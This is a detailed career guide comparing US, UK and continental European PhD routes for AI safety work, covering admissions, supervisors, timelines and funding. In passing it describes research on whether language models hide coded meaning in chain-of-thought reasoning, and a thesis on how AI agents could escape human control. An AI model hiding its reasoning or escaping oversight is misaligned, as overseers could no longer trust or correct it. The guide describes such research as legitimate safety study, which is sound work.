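# US versus UK and European PhD programmes for aspiring AI safety researchers

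## How PhD programmes work in the US, the UK and continental Europe

A PhD is a doctorate that a university awards for a thesis of original research. Oxford calls it a DPhil. People who want to work on AI safety, the study of how to make advanced AI systems reliable and keep them under human control, consider a PhD mainly for the jobs it leads to. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) distinguished research leads, who choose and direct projects, from research contributors, who mainly carry them out. It said that contributors did not need a PhD and leads did not strictly need one, but that most leads had one and it was the default path to the role.

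An American PhD student usually enters with a bachelor's degree, takes courses and exams alongside early research, and finishes after five or six years. A British student usually enters after four years of university study, starts on an agreed topic at once, and finishes in three or four years. Most continental universities require a master's degree first, and many employ their doctoral students. In all these systems, the student works under an academic who is responsible for their research, called a supervisor or, in the US, an advisor.

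### The US: courses, exams, then the thesis

American universities set their own rules and often leave the details to departments, so any general statement has exceptions. In *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, Krishnamurthi (2021) described the usual pattern, drawing on experience of reading thousands of applications. Students can apply straight from a four-year bachelor's degree. A three-year bachelor's, the norm in England, is not a standard route, and some universities may require further study. A master's from another university may not save any time, because the student must meet new requirements and build new working relationships.

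UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) sets out the requirements of one US programme. A new student without a supervisor gets a temporary one, sits in on research groups and tries some first projects. By the end of the second semester, the student must find a permanent supervisor or leave the programme. Students must also take 24 graded units, or about eight three-unit courses, half in their main field and the rest in a minor and two electives. By the end of the sixth semester, computer science students must earn at least a B+ in courses from three different areas, which are grouped so that a machine learning student has to take a course in programming, systems or hardware. All students must also teach for the equivalent of one semester at 20 hours a week and another at 10.

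Berkeley examines its students twice before the thesis. Students take the preliminary exam by their third semester. It is an oral exam of about an hour with two professors, on a syllabus for one research area, and students normally get two attempts. The later qualifying exam, which US students must pass to go on to the thesis, covers the student's own research. The student prepares a 45-minute talk for a committee of four, who interrupt with questions that may range well beyond the topic. Berkeley intends very few students to fail, but two failures can end the PhD. The official deadline for the exam is six semesters, but computer science students usually take it by the end of their fourth year and present their thesis proposal at the same sitting. The department's target for the whole degree is 11 semesters, or five and a half years.

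Stanford University's *Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science* officially lasts six years and has a more organised way of matching students with supervisors. Under Stanford University's *First-Year Research Rotation Program*, students can spend one quarter in each of three research groups, so that both sides can try each other out, and must choose a supervisor by the end of the spring. Spending a second quarter with the same professor counts as choosing them as supervisor. A student and professor who already want to work together can agree to skip the rotations, which makes the first year more like that of a British PhD.

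Stanford's course requirements are lighter than the length of the programme suggests. Students with a computer science degree are automatically exempt from the foundation courses. Everyone must meet the breadth requirement of three courses from three of four areas, but a safety researcher could do so with relevant courses on machine learning theory, machine learning from human preferences and AI governance. Students must also enrol for research units every quarter. Contrary to the common picture of American PhDs, then, Stanford students do not take classes for two years before starting research, though they do postpone committing to a topic.

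Stanford expects a student to reach candidacy, the formal status of someone working towards the thesis, by the end of the second year. The qualifying exam is due by the end of the third year and the thesis proposal by the spring of the fourth. A student who fails the qualifying exam twice is dismissed by default. At the end, the student gives a public talk of about an hour on the thesis and then answers an examining committee's questions in private.

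### The UK: research from the first term

A computer science PhD at the University of Cambridge is three to four years of individual research on a topic that the student and the department have agreed on. There are no graded courses. First-year students complete 12 units of the university's research skills programme and may sit in on master's classes if their supervisor agrees.

The student spends the first year on probation, enrolled for a lesser certificate. The main hurdle comes at the end of that year, when the student submits a report of up to 10,000 words and defends it before two assessors, neither of them the main supervisor. The report is mostly an extended thesis proposal, which must show a clear path to finishing the thesis by the end of the third year. The assessors can ask for a revised version. If the revision also falls short, the student may leave with the certificate but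 cannot go on to the PhD. Two assessors read another report at the end of the second year. The thesis can be up to 60,000 words, and the student defends it in an oral exam, the viva.

This review comes much earlier than an American qualifying exam, and it tests the student's research plan, while the Berkeley exam also tests knowledge of a field. A Cambridge student needs a workable thesis topic within about nine months of arriving. Cambridge's PhD in AI and Society, one option for people interested in governance, also requires a report and an oral exam in the third term.

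Students on the University of Oxford's DPhil in Computer Science apply to transfer from probationary to full DPhil status, normally by the fourth term, at the start of the second year. They confirm that status by the ninth term and must submit the thesis within four years of admission. They also teach at least two sets of classes.

British entry rules vary, and applicants do not always need a master's, although they are often told they do. Oxford asks for a first or a strong upper second in a four-year undergraduate degree, or the same in a three-year degree plus a master's with merit or distinction. For American degrees it normally asks for a grade average of at least 3.5 out of 4, which appears to let a strong American graduate apply without a master's. Applicants with three-year bachelor's degrees do need the extra year, and the length of their degree may also rule them out of US programmes.

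### Centres for doctoral training

A centre for doctoral training (CDT) admits a group of funded students each year and adds taught training to the PhD. The one closest to this subject is the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*, a four-year programme in safe AI. It takes about twelve students a year, with 60 planned over five intakes that began in September 2024. Students spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork, with group and individual assessments, and then work mainly on their own topics. They also spend time with partner organisations in industry or government.

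York accepts a first-class bachelor's degree without a master's, so English graduates whom Oxford would turn away can apply there. It also takes people from law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences, and gives those who cannot program a short course before term starts. It does not award a master's along the way.

York's SAINTS research themes extend safety engineering to AI. They cover testing autonomous systems for open environments, monitoring them in use, transferring control safely between people and machines, and preserving human responsibility. This overlaps with work on the risks from much more capable models, and York's suggested reading includes two well-known papers from that field. But an applicant who wants to study deception in language models should check that York has a suitable supervisor.

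Other centres divide the time differently. At the AI centre that Cambridge runs with Manchester, students complete a postgraduate diploma in Manchester before starting their probationary year at Cambridge.

### Continental Europe

PhD programmes vary across continental Europe. At ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, doctoral students normally hold a master's degree and work under an employment contract, with teaching among their duties. ETH also offers a direct doctorate in computer science for exceptional bachelor's graduates, who take master's-level courses first. Doctoral students at German universities also usually have a master's degree, and a professor often hires them into a paid research post, so getting in feels more like applying for a job than going through an admissions round. One exception is the graduate school in Saarbrücken, which takes bachelor's graduates into a preparatory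 phase before the doctorate.

The ELLIS PhD programme, run by a European network of machine learning researchers, works within these national systems. Each student has two supervisors in different countries and spends at least six months with the second. The home university awards the degree under its own rules, so students still need a master's degree if that university requires one. The arrangement is unusually good for a student who likes one supervisor's topic and another's methods. ELLIS recruits through a central call each autumn.

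### Applying, and the publication bar

In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave (2020) explains that American applicants write a statement of purpose for a committee, while British applicants usually find a supervisor first. The American statement covers the applicant's research experience, broad interests and fit with the department. If it reads too much like a fixed proposal, it may put off reviewers who do not share that interest. In the UK, the applicant contacts an academic, works out a topic and submits a two- or three-page proposal.

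Cambridge applicants should discuss the project with a potential supervisor before they apply, and state in the application that the supervisor is willing to review it. At Oxford, an applicant who meets the academic standard gets an interview only if a supervisor is interested in the research. At York, by contrast, SAINTS applicants need no supervisor or proposal, and the university settles the projects after it has made its offers. Selection for SAINTS includes an interview and group activities on campus.

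In the US, a research record counts most. Gleave, who had helped with admissions at Berkeley, reported that graduate students usually screened the applications before professors saw a shortlist. One colleague had read 120 applications, spending an average of eight minutes on each. Grades only had to be good enough, and publications and recommendation letters decided who got in. Gleave thought admission to a top-five programme extremely unlikely without at least one publication.

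Two years later, Rogers-Smith described higher requirements. A decent chance at a top-20 machine learning programme took, very roughly, a first-author workshop paper (a shorter paper for a side event at a conference) and about third authorship on a paper at a main conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. The top ten required more. Krishnamurthi, who saw the same pressure from the admissions side, said that applicants had flooded the AI fields and that professors in those fields were selecting as though their university ranked one tier higher than it did.

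The two figures are personal estimates, four to six years old, from different people describing different sets of universities. But they point the same way, and an applicant in late 2026 would be safer treating the 2022 figure as a minimum. Oxford does not require publications. The UK is still harder than this suggests, because a place is of little use without funding and competition for funding is severe. However, a good student with one unfinished project has a more plausible case there than at Stanford. Gleave advised applicants who missed a top group to spend a year or two gaining research experience and try again, which would add that time to the dates below.

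### How long it takes

| Programme | Usual entry | Choice of supervisor | Main checks before the thesis | Official length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Four-year bachelor's | By end of first year | Preliminary exam by third semester; qualifying exam usually by end of fourth year | 5.5 years |
| Stanford | Four-year bachelor's | After up to three rotations | Qualifying exam by end of third year; thesis proposal in fourth | 6 years |
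| Cambridge | Supervisor's agreement to review the application | Before applying | Report and oral at end of first year | 3–4 years |
| Oxford | Four-year degree, or three-year degree and master's | During admission | Transfer by about fourth term; confirmation by ninth | 3–4 years |
| York SAINTS | First-class bachelor's, or 2:1 and master's | After the offer | Assessed courses in first six months | 4 years |
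| Continental Europe | Usually a master's | Often through a job application | Varies by university | Usually 3–4 years, often longer in Germany |

Students tend to take longer than the official length of their programme. US programmes have no fixed upper limit, unlike those in some other countries, and Krishnamurthi gave about six years as typical. UC Santa Cruz's *Computer Science and Engineering Ph.D* has a normal length of five to six years. Stanford allows five years from candidacy, so a student who reaches candidacy on schedule could take seven years in total. British limits are tighter, but Oxford's four years run only to the submission of the thesis, and the viva comes after that. A careful student would plan for the upper end of each range.

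Someone who decides just after 2 December 2026 to start a PhD in autumn 2027 has missed Oxford's scholarship deadline. Oxford's previous round had a second deadline in March, so a late applicant with outside funding may get another chance. Cambridge closes its main funding competitions on 8 December, which is feasible only for someone who already has a supervisor and a proposal. From then until 13 May 2027, it considers only complete applications that a named supervisor has invited and for which money is available. US applications are due around the end of the year, many in the first half of December, so applicants must already have their recommendation letters and papers. York leaves the most time if it keeps to its 2025 timetable, when applications closed on 19 May and offers went out in mid-June.

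| Route, starting in autumn 2027 | Finish |
|---|---|
| UK PhD of three to four years | 2030 or 2031 |
| One-year master's, then a UK PhD | 2031 or 2032 |
| US PhD of five to six years | 2032 or 2033 |

A UK student who skips the master's finishes one to three years before an American one. Doing a master's first cuts that lead to two years at most, and a slow British student then finishes in the same year as a fast American one. Someone who already has a master's saves the full time it takes on the British or continental route, but may save almost none on the American one.

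In summer 2028 the Cambridge student defends a thesis plan while the Stanford student is choosing a supervisor. By autumn 2030 the fastest Cambridge students are handing in their theses. The Stanford student, if on schedule, has just passed the qualifying exam and has until spring 2031 to propose a thesis.

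## The arguments for a US programme, for a UK or European one, and for choosing by supervisor

PhD students in the US commit to a topic and a supervisor later than those in the UK, which helps someone likely to change their mind but slows down someone who isn't. Advisers in the AI safety community also disagree about whether a student learns more among people who care about safety or among the strongest researchers who will take them.

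### The strongest department

In 2020 Gleave advised applicants to aim for top groups and to put the quality of the programme ahead of the chance to work on topics they thought important. His first reason was that only the top universities have professors across the whole range of AI research. A second-tier university may have one excellent professor in a particular area, but a student who goes there has in effect already chosen a topic, and Gleave thought people very commonly changed topics as they got to know the field. He also thought that much of the value of a PhD came from conversations with other students. He added that it was hard to keep up with fast-moving areas from published papers alone, and that prestige still seemed to matter when universities hired professors.

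None of this is specific to one country, but in practice it often leads to the US because so many of the broad, strong departments are there. Gleave suggested Berkeley, Stanford and Toronto for combining good supervision with safety work, with Oxford as another good option. He had taken a master's at Cambridge before his Berkeley PhD.

An American PhD is also long enough for students to change direction. Rohin Shah did so when he joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on keeping AI systems under human control. According to CHAI's *Our People*, he began his PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. He switched in his fourth year, about when a Cambridge thesis would have been due, after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. He finished in 2020 and went on to Google DeepMind's safety team.

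Shah started when AI safety was a much smaller field, though. Someone applying in 2026 after a year of safety research already knows the subject, so they are unlikely to change direction as much in their fourth year as Shah did. They may still move from one safety topic to another, but they can often do that under the same supervisor. The argument for breadth is therefore strongest for people who are new to research, or who want to work on safety but don't yet know which part.

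Gleave's advice also depends on students being able to apply research skills learned on one subject to another. He acknowledged that people disagreed about how well ordinary machine learning research prepares someone for safety work. His own compromise was to work on safety at least part-time during the PhD. He thought most supervisors would allow this, especially in the later years, but that applicants should ask beforehand. He also thought it might be better to put learning ahead of immediate impact, because students are much more productive at the end of a PhD than at the start.

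Others reject that trade. In the comments on a later essay by Gleave, *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, one reader wrote that people motivated by existential risk generally shouldn't do PhDs that don't contribute directly to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another said that a PhD is less of a sacrifice than it seems, because a student can ideally do safety research throughout. On either view, the supervisor's subject matters more than the department's rank.

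### Starting at once in the UK or Europe

For a student who already has a good topic and a willing supervisor, the first years of a US programme are mostly a drawback. Berkeley's eight courses would take up time that a Cambridge student could spend on experiments, and a European with a master's degree has probably covered much of the material already. A student on a UK programme will also finish sooner.

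Training is another argument for a UK programme. Chughtai, in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), wrote that a PhD builds research taste, the ability to judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing, because students can work on their own ideas and see how they turn out. If so, time spent on one's own projects is what matters, and a student in the UK gets more of it per year, though a student in the US may get as much in total by staying longer. However, a UK topic agreed before admission may be largely the supervisor's idea, in which case the student gets less practice at choosing.

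British applicants also know who will supervise them, while Berkeley applicants often don't. CHAI's *Work With Us* tells prospective students to apply to the relevant Berkeley graduate programme. They may mention CHAI in the application, but the centre can't review or comment on it, and will discuss supervision only after the university has admitted them. Someone who chooses Berkeley to work with a particular CHAI professor therefore risks finding that the professor has no room for another student.

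The weak point of the British route is that it leaves students little time to recover from a poor choice of topic or supervisor. A Cambridge student who discovers the problem after six months has about three months left before the first-year report. One who discovers it in the second year must either build a thesis from what remains or finish late. Stanford's rotations let a student find this out without losing much time.

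An applicant can reduce this risk by working with the supervisor before the PhD, through a master's project, an internship or a job as a research assistant. This serves much the same purpose as a rotation. The ideal candidate for a British PhD has already finished a project with the supervisor and wants to do another. An applicant who has only had two video calls with the supervisor and written a three-page proposal has much weaker grounds for committing.

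Berkeley also attracts people who had European options, which may be some evidence for choosing a US programme. Of the four PhD students whom CHAI lists as starting in 2022, three had studied at European universities, including one with a master's from Amsterdam and one with a master's from Oxford. They chose Berkeley's longer programme although they were well placed to get into a shorter one. But the list can't include anyone who turned Berkeley down, so it doesn't show how many people chose Europe instead.

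### Supervisor before country

Many people who advise on PhDs would start with the choice of supervisor. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* said that a great mentor outweighed the other considerations. Gleave's later essay on PhDs said that it "matters enormously" where a student goes, but much of its reasoning was about individual supervisors. He compared professors in top departments to senior team leads at the best industrial labs, and called direct supervision by one of them a very good deal for the student. In his view, a good supervisor is more a mentor than a boss. Students absorb the supervisor's ways of judging research, eventually disagree with many of them, and by then are on their way to becoming research leads.

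Being near other safety researchers is a separate benefit. When a reader of Chughtai's post listed twelve universities, someone replied that Berkeley has historically had the largest concentration of people thinking about existential risk from AI, with close ties to the wider Bay Area community. The respondent also recommended Toronto and, partly for their student groups, the universities around Boston, but generally advised thinking more about supervisors with similar interests than about universities.

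A 2019 exchange concerned how much weight like-minded colleagues deserve. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) reported career advice from a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied long-term risks to humanity. The advice included a list of good universities for safety work, with Oxford in the top tier. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, a critic found the ranking hard to justify unless being in the UK was a large bonus. The critic listed Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington as the top computer science departments.

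Carey replied that he was ranking places specifically for safety work, and that he might be biased towards those he knew. Oxford had about ten computer science PhD students interested in safety, a few researchers and FHI scholarships. Imperial College London had two students and one professor. Carey agreed that people who wanted to become professors, or who didn't plan to work on safety during the PhD, should use an ordinary computer science ranking.

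The critic objected that Carey's method missed people who wanted AI to benefit society but didn't take part in certain online communities, and that it overrated like-minded peers and underrated extremely competent ones. The critic would pick the university that was best at the chosen research topic or offered a good fit with a strong supervisor, and would go by the programme's general strength if neither the topic nor the supervisor was clear. Relying on a single supervisor, rather than on two or three possible ones, could backfire.

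That last rule is better than either ranking, and it still holds up, because it gives different answers to different applicants and doesn't depend on any one institute surviving, as Carey's ranking does. Oxford's four-year limit means nearly all of his ten students should have finished by now. By the Future of Humanity Institute's own account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. A student who chose Oxford because of Carey's list and started in autumn 2020 would have spent the whole degree beside an institute that couldn't recruit and that closed at about the time the thesis was due.

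### Who takes students in late 2026

CHAI is still the most obvious place to look, but it is smaller than its reputation might suggest. In its progress report, CHAI (2022) counted roughly 25 PhD students, with branches at the University of Michigan and Cornell. The centre now lists 20, of whom twelve started between 2020 and 2022 and only six between 2023 and 2025. The most recent started in autumn 2025 under Stuart Russell, the centre's best-known professor. The list is not well maintained and some of the earlier students have probably left, so the real number may be lower.

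Applicants should read the faculty list with the same care. It still shows one psychologist as a Berkeley professor, above a note that she will move to Princeton in July 2018. Two of the newer Berkeley members work mainly on health, inequality and social science. An applicant who wants to study, say, deception in language models should count only the professors who might supervise that topic, and there will be far fewer of them than the centre lists.

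Berkeley also has supervisors who are not on CHAI's faculty list. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential research agenda, runs a group there. He is also chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. This second role could bring his students more contacts and interesting problems, or leave him less time for them, and only his students can say which. Berkeley's advantage is that a student whose first choice of supervisor falls through has others nearby, and anyone at the university may attend CHAI's weekly seminars.

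Gleave noted in 2020 that FHI, at Oxford, couldn't take PhD students directly, so they needed a supervisor in a department. FHI has since closed, but students still need a departmental supervisor. Michael Cohen, for example, did his doctorate under Michael Osborne, studying the conditions in which advanced AI agents would escape human control, and then moved to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher. Owain Evans, who worked on alignment full-time at FHI, now leads a group in Berkeley, although he keeps an Oxford affiliation. An applicant therefore needs to find someone at Oxford who will supervise a safety thesis from 2027, rather than rely on a list of people affiliated with the university. Oxford also has centres for doctoral training in the fundamentals of AI and in statistics and machine learning. A commenter on Chughtai's post recommended them in 2024 but warned that such centres accepted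 only about 10% of applicants.

Cambridge lost its most prominent safety supervisor in 2024, when David Krueger left after three years. A student who had joined him in 2022 would have been about two years into the PhD. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. It still links him to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which could mislead someone looking for a supervisor there. He is on leave for 2026 and not accepting new students, so following him to Montreal may not be possible either.

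Cambridge applicants also need to check which department a supervisor recruits through. In *Prospective students*, a supervisor there sought one or two students for autumn 2026 through the PhD in Engineering, so someone who applied only to computer science would have missed the opening. She also offered a joint place with Moritz Hardt through Cambridge's programme with Tübingen in Germany. Her broad subject is "AI for good", which may not cover an applicant's safety topic. The deadlines, including for references, were 17 November 2025 for the joint programme and 2 December for Engineering. If those dates are the same this year, both have passed.

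In continental Europe, one supervisor to consider is Vincent Corruble at Sorbonne University in Paris. He works on systems of several interacting agents, has turned to how people and AI agents can develop safe cooperation and trust, and visited CHAI in 2019. In Toronto, which Gleave recommended for other supervisors, Zhijing Jin works on safety among multiple language-model agents. She also has a post at a Max Planck Institute in Germany and advises students through the ELLIS network, so a student who chooses her may not have to choose only one country.

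### How much of the supervisor a student gets

A famous supervisor may have little time for each student, while a less well-known academic with three students might read every draft. Russell supervises or co-supervises at least 11 of CHAI's 20 listed PhD students, five of them jointly with another professor, as well as several postdoctoral researchers. A new student in a group like this will probably get much of their daily help from older students and postdocs, which can work very well if those people are good and willing to help.

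There is no good evidence that either country does better on this. The Postgraduate Research Experience Survey doesn't cover American universities. *Nature*'s surveys of doctoral students are international, but their respondents are volunteers from across the sciences, and neither source separates out AI students. Even a reliable national average would be little help, because an applicant is choosing between a few supervisors who may be nothing like the average.

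Current students know more. The most useful ones to ask are at least halfway through, and a former student who left early may be more candid still. An applicant could ask them:

- How often did you meet your supervisor alone in the past two months, and who reads your drafts?
- Has anyone in the group changed topic? How late, and how much time did it cost them?
- What happened to the last student who fell out with the supervisor?
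- How much of your time can you give to safety work that isn't part of the supervisor's own projects?
- Is the supervisor planning a sabbatical, a company job or a move, and who would take over?
- Where did the last few students go, including those who didn't finish?

Asking whether a supervisor might leave matters most in the UK, where students have less time to recover if that happens. The applicant should also ask the supervisor directly, and ask a second academic in the department whether they would be willing to take over.

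### Making up for a weak local group

A student can have a good supervisor and no safety researchers nearby. Gleave thought that students could often collaborate with people elsewhere, through industrial internships or visits to other academic labs. Chughtai suggested that students in a poor environment could also work from a safety hub such as Berkeley, Boston or London. London is close enough to Oxford and Cambridge for regular visits.

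CHAI's internship is one organised way to do this. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* describes placements of 12 to 16 weeks with a mentor, either in Berkeley or remotely, and most projects lead to a first-author workshop paper. International applicants were welcome, and the pay was $5,000 a month in person or $3,500 remotely. Applications for 2026 closed on 5 October 2025, so a student needs to plan well ahead. Sixteen weeks is about a tenth of a three-year PhD, which is reasonable if the project becomes a thesis chapter but a lot of time to spend on unrelated work.

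Several people have used the internship to supplement a PhD elsewhere. Alex Turner interned at CHAI while he was a student at Oregon State University, later returned as a research fellow, and then joined Google DeepMind's alignment team. Dylan Cope combined a PhD at the Safe and Trusted AI training centre at King's College London with a visiting position at Imperial and an internship at CHAI. Austin Tripp was finishing a Cambridge PhD on machine learning for molecules when he went to CHAI to model how human preferences change over time. His case is perhaps the most encouraging for someone whose supervisor is strong but works outside AI safety.

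A second supervisor offers steadier help than a visit. ELLIS includes one in the degree, and elsewhere a professor may agree to share supervision with an outside safety researcher. This works best if the local supervisor is good at the underlying methods and the outside researcher knows the safety problem. The local supervisor still has to accept the work as a thesis, so the student should get that agreement before taking up the place.

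## Funding, fees and the right to work

A supervisor who is happy to take on a safety thesis still needs funding for it, and whoever provides the money often has some say over the topic. In the US, the money usually comes from the supervisor's research grants. British students rely mostly on research councils, training centres and one-off grants, while many continental universities employ their doctoral students.

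### The US: a job in the supervisor's group

UC Berkeley promises its doctoral students in computer science full support, including fees and health insurance, as long as they make good progress. In the first year, this support may be a fellowship, which leaves the student free to explore research options. After that, it typically comes from a half-time job as a research assistant, except in terms when the student teaches.

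In an American PhD, the supervisor is usually also the student's employer and pays them from a grant for a particular project. If the grant runs short, the supervisor may suggest extra teaching or a summer internship, and the department has only limited money to cover a temporary gap. A student's freedom to change research area therefore depends partly on who has a grant at the time, and Berkeley advises students who want to switch to ask whether the new supervisor can pay them next semester.

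The University of California's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* lists pay for half-time research assistants at $3,174 to $4,480 a month from 1 October 2026, or $38,088 to $53,760 over twelve months, before tax. Applicants should ask where on the scale their department would place them. The student workers' contract runs to the end of 2029 and raises the bottom of the scale by 6% a year, according to UC Davis' *Contract Highlights*.

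The University of California's *2026-27 Tuition and Fee Levels* (2025) lists $13,722 in tuition and a $1,344 services fee for every PhD student, plus $15,102 for those from outside California. Americans from other states can avoid the extra charge after a year by becoming California residents, but students on visas can't. Berkeley pays it for its international doctoral students, even while they teach. The charge drops to zero when a student reaches candidacy, which at Berkeley often means the end of the fourth year. By then it has added about $60,000 to the cost of an overseas student, which gives a supervisor with a small grant a reason to prefer an American.

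Other campuses are less generous. At UC Santa Cruz, research grants cover the extra charge only for students who work on them at least quarter-time. The tuition benefit for teaching assistants does not cover it, according to the university's *Prospective students* page, though some departments pay it anyway.

Applicants should separate pay from benefits when they compare offers. The University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) values the package of one researcher at Irvine, who was at the top of the pay scale and a nonresident with dependents, at $102,943. Wages made up $52,212 of that, and the rest was fees, insurance and childcare.

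### The UK: stipends and the overseas fee

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which runs the government's research councils, funds PhD students with a stipend of at least £21,805 for 2026–27 and £5,238 towards fees, according to its *Guidance for training grant holders*. The minimum stipend in London is £23,805, according to Prospects' *Research Council funding*. The stipend is tax-free. The University of York adds that students pay no national insurance or student loan repayments on it, and no council tax unless they live with people who aren't researchers.

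A UKRI studentship may also include around £5,000 a year for research costs, according to FindAPhD's *Introduction to the UKRI PhD Studentship and Stipends*. That won't cover much training of large models, so it is worth asking separately about computing resources if the research requires it.

The supervisor's influence over who gets a place depends on the type of award. One commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* said that places funded by a supervisor's grant depend almost entirely on that supervisor's opinion, while training centres have their own criteria and look more at grades. Another said that UKRI was renaming its schemes, so applicants may see "doctoral focal award" instead of "centre for doctoral training" (CDT).

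Each research council limits the share of its awards that can go to international students. The awards also cover fees only at the home rate, and British universities charge overseas students several times as much. The university may waive the difference or find the money elsewhere. York covers all costs for the students it funds, but has few such places for people from abroad. Overseas applicants should get written confirmation of who will pay the difference before accepting an offer.

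Home students can also struggle to get funding. UKRI funded 22% fewer new doctoral students in 2024–25 than in 2015–16, although it spent 32% more in cash terms, and it expects the cost per student to keep rising. Admission and funding deadlines can also differ. The University of Cambridge accepts applications for its PhD in AI and Society until 4 May 2027, long after the December funding deadline, so someone who applies in March could easily get a place without funding.

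### Continental Europe: a salary

Most German universities pay doctoral researchers on the public pay scale for the federal states. From February 2025, a full-time post at the usual grade started at about €4,630 a month before tax, or roughly €55,600 a year. A single person pays more than a third of that in tax and social insurance, but the insurance includes a pension and unemployment benefit. Computer science departments often offer full-time contracts, while many other fields offer contracts for half or two-thirds of full-time hours, so pay depends on the percentage in the job advert as well as the grade.

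Doctoral students at German public universities usually pay only a small charge each semester, whatever their nationality. This makes Germany attractive to someone from outside Europe who can't get a British fee waiver. The drawback, similar to the American one, is that a professor who hires with project money needs somebody to do that project.

### What is left after rent

The examples below use illustrative figures of £800 a month for rent in Cambridge, $1,500 a month for rent in Berkeley, and £30,000 for the UK overseas fee.

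| Student | Yearly income | Fees the student pays | Rent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, home student on minimum stipend | £21,805 | £0 | £9,600 | £12,205 |
| UK, overseas student with fee waiver | £21,805 | £0 | £9,600 | £12,205 |
| UK, overseas student without waiver | £21,805 | £24,762 | £9,600 | −£12,557 |
| Berkeley, home or overseas, lowest pay | $38,088 | $0 | $18,000 | $20,088 before tax |
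| Berkeley, home or overseas, highest pay | $53,760 | $0 | $18,000 | $35,760 before tax |

At $1.30 to the pound, the British student who pays no fees has about $15,900 left. Income tax could close most of the gap with the lowest-paid Berkeley student, but not with the highest-paid one. For an overseas student, the fee waiver matters far more than any difference in stipends, because without it the fees at the British university would exceed the stipend.

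### When the grant comes with a topic

A grant can closely define a PhD student's work, as with the *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* in the University of Cambridge's engineering department. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds the studentship, which covers fees and maintenance for a home or overseas student. Applicants should have a first degree in engineering or a related subject, and ideally some experience of software development or language-model research.

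The student spends the first 18 months on one of two projects on chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. In one, the student rewords the reasoning and checks whether the answers get worse. If they do, the model may have been using the words for something other than their plain meaning, perhaps as a code, and the student then looks for the cause. In the other, a person or a second model tries to predict the answer from the reasoning. The success rate measures how transparent the reasoning is, and the student can use it as a reward in training.

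After the student has completed this work "to the highest standard", the student, the supervisor and Coefficient Giving decide together what comes next. The funder therefore still has a say in the PhD after the first 18 months, and the terms don't specify who judges the standard or what happens if the three disagree. The timing is also awkward, because the student would have to present a thesis plan at the first-year review, before the second half of the PhD has been decided.

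Someone who already wants to study chain of thought loses very little by taking a place funded for that topic, and gets to work on a real safety problem. Someone who hopes to develop their own research agenda should ask the supervisor, before applying, whether the money is guaranteed for the full degree, whether the funder can veto a new topic, and how much of the first project can go into the thesis.

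Other British studentships fix the topic too. Oxford Brookes University's *PhD Studentship* (2026), which closed in May, offered £21,805 a year for three years to work on "intrinsically-aligned machine learning". The University of Oxford's *Industry studentships* include a more flexible four-year place in technical AI governance and safety under Maike Osborne and Robert Trager, starting in October 2027. The student has some choice within the project, which ranges from checking how a company trained a model to auditing AI systems without exposing private data. It doesn't require a master's. Applications are open until 27 January 2027, which makes it one of the best remaining options for people who missed Oxford's main scholarship deadline.

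### Safety fellowships in the current cycle

An outside fellowship can free a student from depending on the supervisor's grants. The best-known is the *Technical PhD Fellowships* programme, run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. It paid tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 stipend in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research costs. The institute isn't accepting applications in autumn 2026 and has no date for reopening.

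The fellowship also required fellows to agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they joined a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing, even on a safety team. If the fellowship returns, anyone who hopes to work at one of those companies should check whether this condition still applies.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* is open, but it no longer pays tuition or living costs, so it can only add to other funding. It supports research on problems among several AI agents with different goals, and generally excludes work on aligning one AI with one person. The previous round had 240 applications for 14 places, according to the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

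Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is the more useful option for most applicants. It covers graduate study, including a master's, so it could pay for the extra year that many British and continental PhDs require. One past recipient used it for a master's in machine learning at University College London and later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving favours people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose funding restricts their research or requires them to teach. A Berkeley student whose grant ties them to unrelated research might have a good case, even with a full salary.

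| Funding | Amount | Eligible applicants | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, $600 for wellbeing | Any country; current students or those starting in 2027 | 20 December 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | No fixed amount; applicants propose a budget | Any country | None; decisions usually within six weeks |
| University of Oxford, AI governance and safety | Full course fees and a stipend for four years | First or strong upper second, or international equivalent | 27 January 2027 |
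| Future of Life Institute | Previously $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees | Paused | No date set |

### US research funding since 2025

American funding used to be the safer choice but is now harder to rely on. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, cancelled more than a thousand research grants. That spring it initially offered 1,000 graduate fellowships, about half the previous year's number, then added 500 more. Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can hold these fellowships. The White House then proposed to cut the foundation's budget by more than half, but in January 2026 Congress approved only a small cut.

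Universities reacted to the uncertainty by admitting fewer students. In October 2025, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences cut PhD places in its science division by more than three quarters for two years. Computer science is outside that division, and AI professors can often raise money from companies and philanthropists, so safety applicants may be less exposed to cuts than biology applicants. They should still ask a prospective supervisor which grants would fund them and when those grants end.

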